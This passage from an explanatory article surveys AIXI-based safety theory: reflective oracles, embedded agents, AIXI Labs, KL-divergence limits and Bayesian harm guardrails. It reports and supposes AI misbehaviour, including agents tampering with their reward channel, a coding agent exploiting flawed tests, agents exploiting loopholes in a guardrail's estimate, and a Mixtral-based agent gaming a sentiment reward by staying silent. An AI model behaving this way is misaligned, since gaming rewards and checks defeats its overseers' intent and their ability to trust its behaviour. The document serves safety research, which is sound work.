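The same gap appears when two AIXI agents meet. Each would have to predict an agent that is also predicting it, and neither is among the other's hypotheses. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best response to any belief about which strategies in the class the other players use.

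A small class can meet the condition easily. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some cycle $t$, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best response is also in the class. For larger classes, several authors proved that meeting the condition is impossible under various assumptions.

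Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, solve the problem for a very large class. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine $T$ outputs $\alpha$ on input $x$ greater than $p$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

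Letting the oracle answer randomly removes the contradiction that D created for computable predictors. Suppose $T$ asks the oracle whether $T$ will output $\alpha$ with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, $T$ would never output $\alpha$, and if it always answered no, $T$ would always output $\alpha$, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, $T$ outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

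The oracle also assigns the possible outputs the probability that $T$ never produces one, so its predictions add up to 1. This removes missing probability, and therefore the death effect, for agents of this kind too.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to build a class that contains its own optimal strategies, and they proved that one such oracle is limit computable. Their convergence result was for Thompson sampling in games unknown to the players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies what was missing for Kalai and Lehrer's original question about players who maximise expected reward in a known game.

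It also gives more complete proofs of many of the 2016 results, including the one for unknown games. There are limit computable strategies such that, in any computable game with any number of players, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the others converges to 1.

This shows that the truth can be among the hypotheses even in a world with several ideal agents. But the oracle is only limit computable, so the theorem does not cover a program that must act by a deadline.

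### Agents that predict their own actions

A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about others like itself, but the agent's own actions are still external inputs to its hypotheses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent's hypotheses instead describe whole universes, each of which determines both the percepts and the agent's own actions. The agent learns about itself and its surroundings together, and evidence about one can be evidence about the other.

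This can change which action is best. Suppose two copies of the same agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A standard agent treats the other's choice as fixed, so defecting is always better by 1. An agent that believes with probability $p$ that its copy will choose as it does expects $3p$ from cooperating and $4-3p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 2/3. The paper's agents reason this way, and the paper shows that they converge to a corresponding kind of equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses.

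The paper again uses reflective oracles to satisfy that condition for a class that includes all computable universes. It also proves that a Solomonoff prior over universes always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment, because a universe that contains similar agents has a shorter description. AIXI has no such dependence, so a theorem about what AIXI would do in a world of similar agents need not hold for an embedded agent with the same rewards and preference for short programs.

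A universe hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, so it could also represent a fault that makes the computer choose them at random. In principle, that removes the reason AIXI would accept such a fault for a reward of 0.01. Like AIXI, MC-AIXI does not predict its own actions. It only adds each one to its context, so more search will not make it expect to act differently after its computer is damaged.

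## Carrying a guarantee over to trained neural networks

Unlike AIXI, a language model has no list of weighted hypotheses and no explicit search over plans. Any beliefs, goals and planning it has must come from training, for which its developers choose the data and procedure. Applying a theorem about AIXI to such a model therefore requires the further claim that training produces something enough like AIXI for the theorem to matter. AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit publicly announced in July 2026, works on that claim. Wyeth is its founder and director, Hutter its research director and Ebtekar its founding research scientist.

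### Do trained agents converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs uses variants of AIXI to work out how a powerful agent could go wrong and what would prevent it, and plans to test the answers on agents built on language models. Its founders believe that agents that keep learning from rewards over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They add that this belief "needs to be made more rigorous", and they list four doubts:

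- how to model an agent that reasons about itself while it improves
- how limits on computation and model size interact with the preference for short programs
- how an ideal predictor should turn the universal distribution into one that adds up to 1
- whether some limit computable predictor is better than Solomonoff's

The last two doubts are about the ideal, so the founders have not yet settled which AIXI the networks are supposed to approach. *From AGI to ASI* also treats the universal agent as the endpoint of machine intelligence, but Wyeth and Hutter co-wrote it, so it is not independent support.

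The most developed part of the case concerns prediction. In the group's position paper, Ebtekar and colleagues start from the problem that data alone never give a reason to prefer one prediction over another. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and a learner has seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value at 0. To predict that 0 maps to 0, the learner needs a bias towards simple functions. It can't get this bias from experience with earlier problems, because the same counting argument applies to the whole sequence of problems.

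Their answer is Solomonoff's predictor on a machine that can also read a store $q$ of background data, such as a snapshot of the web. They call this store an oracle, but unlike a halting oracle it holds only data. A program is then short if it is easy to write for someone who has $q$. They prove that, on any sequence, this predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the sequence that the rival's code contains and $q$ lacks. For example, a rival with 1,000 bits of next year's share prices in its code can have a total loss about 1,000 bits lower when predicting those prices, but the same number of unrelated random bits would not help it.

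The predictor is still uncomputable, so we still need to show that networks resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Random weights therefore favour simple functions to some extent. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this preference extends to all short programs and how practical training affects it. A short program also need not correspond to a narrow network. Program R in the earlier example is only 2 bits long but runs for 47 million steps, which a small network that does a fixed amount of work per prediction cannot imitate.

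For now, the theorems are a source of hypotheses. AIXI Labs says in a job advert that it plans experiments to test theoretically predicted risk factors, such as deception or power-seeking, in agents built on language models, and that it will report honestly where the proposed remedies fail. The person hired would build the group's experimental capability almost from scratch.

### Reward as a message

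A commenter on the announcement objected that AIXI Labs has to distinguish two claims. The commenter finds it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to think that the systems that companies actually train also converge to it.

In AIXI's formalism, reward is the quantity to maximise, whereas in practice people choose rewards to communicate what they want a system to do. The difference hardly matters for a program that plays computer games and is too weak to cheat, but it matters a great deal for a capable agent. Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in the process that provides its reward. The commenter replies that this is unsurprising, because such an agent solves a problem in which the reward never had to communicate what people want.

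Companies have to care about the message, because a model that ignored it would be useless to them. According to the commenter, they have settled on training with human text followed by reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel, because people can then judge the rewards easily and roughly predict how the model will generalise. On this view, companies will adopt longer horizons only if they can still communicate the message to the model. The commenter would model the situation as an assistance game, in which the agent does not know what a person wants and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. To argue for convergence, the group would have to show a sequence of agents that keep improving at this game until one ignores the message as AIXI does.

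Replying to other comments in the same discussion, members of the team wrote that they will not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI, and would if anything advocate against it, but also that language models are the best known approximation of AIXI. Neither remark answers the objection, which is about where commercial training leads. Wyeth provisionally holds a more modest view, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. The objection does not refute this view, because AIXI can be worth studying even if no network ever approaches it. But the view gives no reason to expect a theorem about AIXI to be true of a network.

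The researcher Alex Turner raises a related objection, that "reward is not the optimization target". Reward changes a network's weights during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else. Replying in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth grants that today's models do not receive rewards while they work. But companies want models that learn continually over long tasks, and such a model would be updated many times during a task and could probably tell how well it was doing. Wyeth thinks this training would push it towards something very like AIXI's objective.

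He lists three ways the model could still end up with another goal. Its rewards may work differently after deployment, its goal may change when it reflects on itself, or it may have pursued a proxy for reward all along. He now worries less about the last two. Training reinforces getting reward on a huge range of tasks, and if the model's goal broke when, say, the year changed, he would expect its abilities to break too.

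That last step seems weak. Suppose two coding agents earn reward whenever their programs pass the tests, but one wants to pass the tests and the other wants its program to work. If the tests are good, the two behave alike throughout training and become equally skilled. They behave differently only when a test has a flaw that the first agent exploits, and the second agent is still just as skilled. Generalising well about how the world works doesn't determine which of several goals a network has if those goals all produced the same behaviour in training. Wyeth remains unsure whether there is a problem here.

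Another commenter objected that AIXI cannot capture such failures because its definition fixes the goal in advance. Wyeth points out that AIXI has to learn how its environment generates reward, so a bad hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave it with a persistent false belief about what earns reward. From outside, this might look much like a wrong goal. The dogmatic prior shows that such beliefs are possible, but not that training produces them.

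### Constants that ruin a guarantee

Wyeth writes that statements about AIXI will hold only "asymptotically for real systems (at best)". He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive constant factors, and he thinks these factors would probably spoil an attempt to give a system human values. He aims instead for a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals.

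*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that shows how large the constants can be. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the agent values its best plan at $-1$ or less. With $L=100$, this happens if the agent sees a 2 per cent chance of receiving $-100$ forever, because even with the maximum reward of 1 the rest of the time, the plan is worth only $0.98-2=-1.02$. The mentor also takes over at random times, which become rarer as the agent continues.

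Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own planning never brings about a simple event, of a kind a program can recognise, before a mentor has done so. They also prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its mentors, a guarantee that the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter lacked. But with one mentor, $L=100$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment with prior weight $2^{-100}$, the bound on the total squared shortfall exceeds the largest shortfall possible until about $3\times10^{19}$ steps have passed, which takes about 800 million years at a thousand steps per second. The mentor's random turns also get longer over time, and with these settings they still fill about 70 per cent of the agent's time after a million steps.

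A worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, and the agent may do well much sooner than the bound guarantees. Still, this agent is an ideal one with an exact mixture and a proven rate, whereas no rate is known for trained networks or AIXI.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who train a language model with rewards usually penalise it for straying from the original model, which was trained only to predict text. This is meant to keep its behaviour within what people might do, even if the reward is flawed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses algorithmic information theory to examine how far this protection goes.

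The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained agent from the original model. It measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's behaviour gives an observer that the agent produced it and not the original model. This is expressed in bits or nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the agent always does something that the original model would do with probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 attempts.

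One problem is that the original model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose people never press a certain button but the model presses it in 0.5 per cent of cases. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has a divergence of 0 from the model and an infinite divergence from the people.

The theorem describes a worse problem. The imitator $\xi$ is a Bayesian mixture in Solomonoff's style that has watched trusted people act and predicts what they would do next. The agent maximises a utility function $U$, and Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal utility is unacceptably dangerous. Let $E$ be an event that occurs now for the first time, $h$ the history so far, and $v$ any value below the best attainable one. Then some policy is worth more than $v$ and has a divergence from the imitator, for the rest of its life, of at most

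$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)\ \text{bits},$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for each object and the constant $d$ covers the code of a simple planner.

For each hypothesis about the people, the proof adds a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows the high-value policy. The variant's program is longer by the number of bits in the formula. Data from before $E$ cannot change the variant's weight relative to the original, as with the variants that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers. The imitator must therefore reserve a fixed share of its probability for the dangerous policy, which allows the agent to follow that policy, whereas such variants make the pessimistic agent cautious.

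If the four terms add up to 80 bits, a lifetime budget of 55 nats is too large, even though it is only 0.000055 nats per token when spread over a million tokens (pieces of text). More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance, another common way to compare two policies, works even worse. Even if the imitation is perfect, the policy optimized under that limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed utility.

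### A teacher with a divergence budget

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the best openly available predictors at the time. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

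A fixed penalty per token did not work well because the reward outweighed it once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, and a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral in each conversation could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

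With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence uses so few tokens that many exchanges fit into one conversation. The agent used most of the 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the rest. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

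The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologised for bothering them. If so, an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral is more than 10 nats away from the people whose text Mixtral learned to predict. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Developers should therefore track the total divergence, because the divergence per token falls as the conversation gets longer, even if the behaviour gets worse.

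The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent named first.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The experiment supports the part of the theorem's argument in which an imitator allows simple behaviour that no person would show, and a reward-seeking agent adopts it. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward. The experiment used one model, one opening and one crude reward, and nobody was in danger. Cohen and colleagues use the theorem as a warning, which requires much less than a guarantee does. If a safeguard fails even with an ideal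 imitator, its users need a separate reason to trust it with a real one.

Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. If the people press the button 30 per cent of the time under one hypothesis and never under another, the imitator gives pressing a probability of 0. It asks for help with the leftover probability. With high probability, an agent that stays within a given budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the people.

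This guarantee applies only to an imitator that nobody can build yet. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, then for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability, the imitator has to consider hypotheses whose share of the weight is as small as about $10^{-32}$. An ensemble of ten networks might serve as a substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every plausible hypothesis.

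### Harm bounds from an exact posterior

The same cautious selection of hypotheses can also be used to check someone else's agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that blocks a proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so they look for an upper bound on it.

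The method ranks the theories by posterior weight, which is their weight given the data. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm probability that any kept theory assigns is at least the true harm probability, for every action at every time. The proof again uses the gambler's inequality from BoMAI.

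Suppose three theories have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.062, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an average above 0.1 allows this one. The cautious guardrail with $\alpha=0.1$ keeps all three theories and uses the highest probability, 0.5, so it blocks the action.

If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the harm probability that theory assigns, then uses the harm probability from the theory with the largest product. After enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability. But the guarantee includes no bound on how much data is enough, and an agent's experience rarely consists of independent draws.

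Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a game with ten actions. A hidden vector of ten bits determined the average reward of each action, and the game exploded if a single reward exceeded a threshold, so seeking high rewards put the agent at risk. There are only 1,024 possible vectors, so a program can calculate the posterior exactly. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each guardrail.

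With $\alpha$ near 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked almost nothing, and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average. The theorem covers only values near 0, because 99 per cent confidence with a prior weight of 1/1,024 requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00001. Even in a game this small, the guardrail lost most of its usefulness when $\alpha$ was low enough for the guarantee to hold.

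The threshold must also be chosen carefully. Many agents still died under a guardrail that knew the true vector and allowed any action with a harm probability up to 0.1, since 25 actions in a row at that limit have a 93 per cent chance of killing the agent.

### When a network estimates the posterior

No one can list all theories of the real world, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the posterior. They describe the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, including how to stop the agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate. In the example with three theories, suppose the network gives the third theory a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1. That theory, the only one that predicted harm, then falls below the cut-off, and the bound drops from 0.5 to 0.02.

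*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Scientist AI can serve as a guardrail that rejects another system's action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. If a question assumes something with a probability near zero, the answer is unreliable, so the guardrail can refuse that question too.

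In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a possible replacement for the exact bound. Their predictor is a network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A preparatory step rewrites the training data so that the network never treats a claim as a fact. For example, a statement on a web page that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a particular source made that claim on a particular date, and the network must infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. The training must also never reward the network for the effects of its predictions on the world.

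Their theorem is about the training process. Call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would cause a given harm with a probability above a set limit. Sort all possible predictors into bands by how badly they fit the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Then

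$$\Pr[\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}]\le C\,R.$$

If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If $C$ is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

The inequality is little more than arithmetic, so its usefulness depends on how small $R$ and $C$ are. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If a plan needs 100 such errors and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance, the probability that all of them occur is $10^{-100}$. But the errors may not be independent, because a network answers all questions with the same weights. One misconception about what counts as harm could produce all 100 errors, without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues also argue that $C$ is small because the training contains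 no signal that favours harmful outcomes, so any increase would be an accident. The paper reports no experiments and no estimate of either number for an actual network.

The new theorem also guarantees something different from the 2024 bound. The earlier guardrail used the most alarming plausible theory. The new predictor is meant to estimate the posterior probability, which is the average over theories. In the example, that is 0.062 instead of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues state that their result is relative to this average, not to the truth. Even a perfect predictor could therefore allow an action that is dangerous under the true theory. They also state that the result doesn't cover harm from misuse, deliberately misleading queries, or honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

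The theorem also does not cover the language models in use today, because developers train them on people's reactions to their answers. The predictor would not start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that continues training one with their objective and rewritten data, to see whether the result is safer and reasons more accurately. That experiment would not measure $C$ or $R$. Until someone measures them, the bound amounts to a pair of hypotheses about training, and a guardrail built this way has no numerical guarantee.
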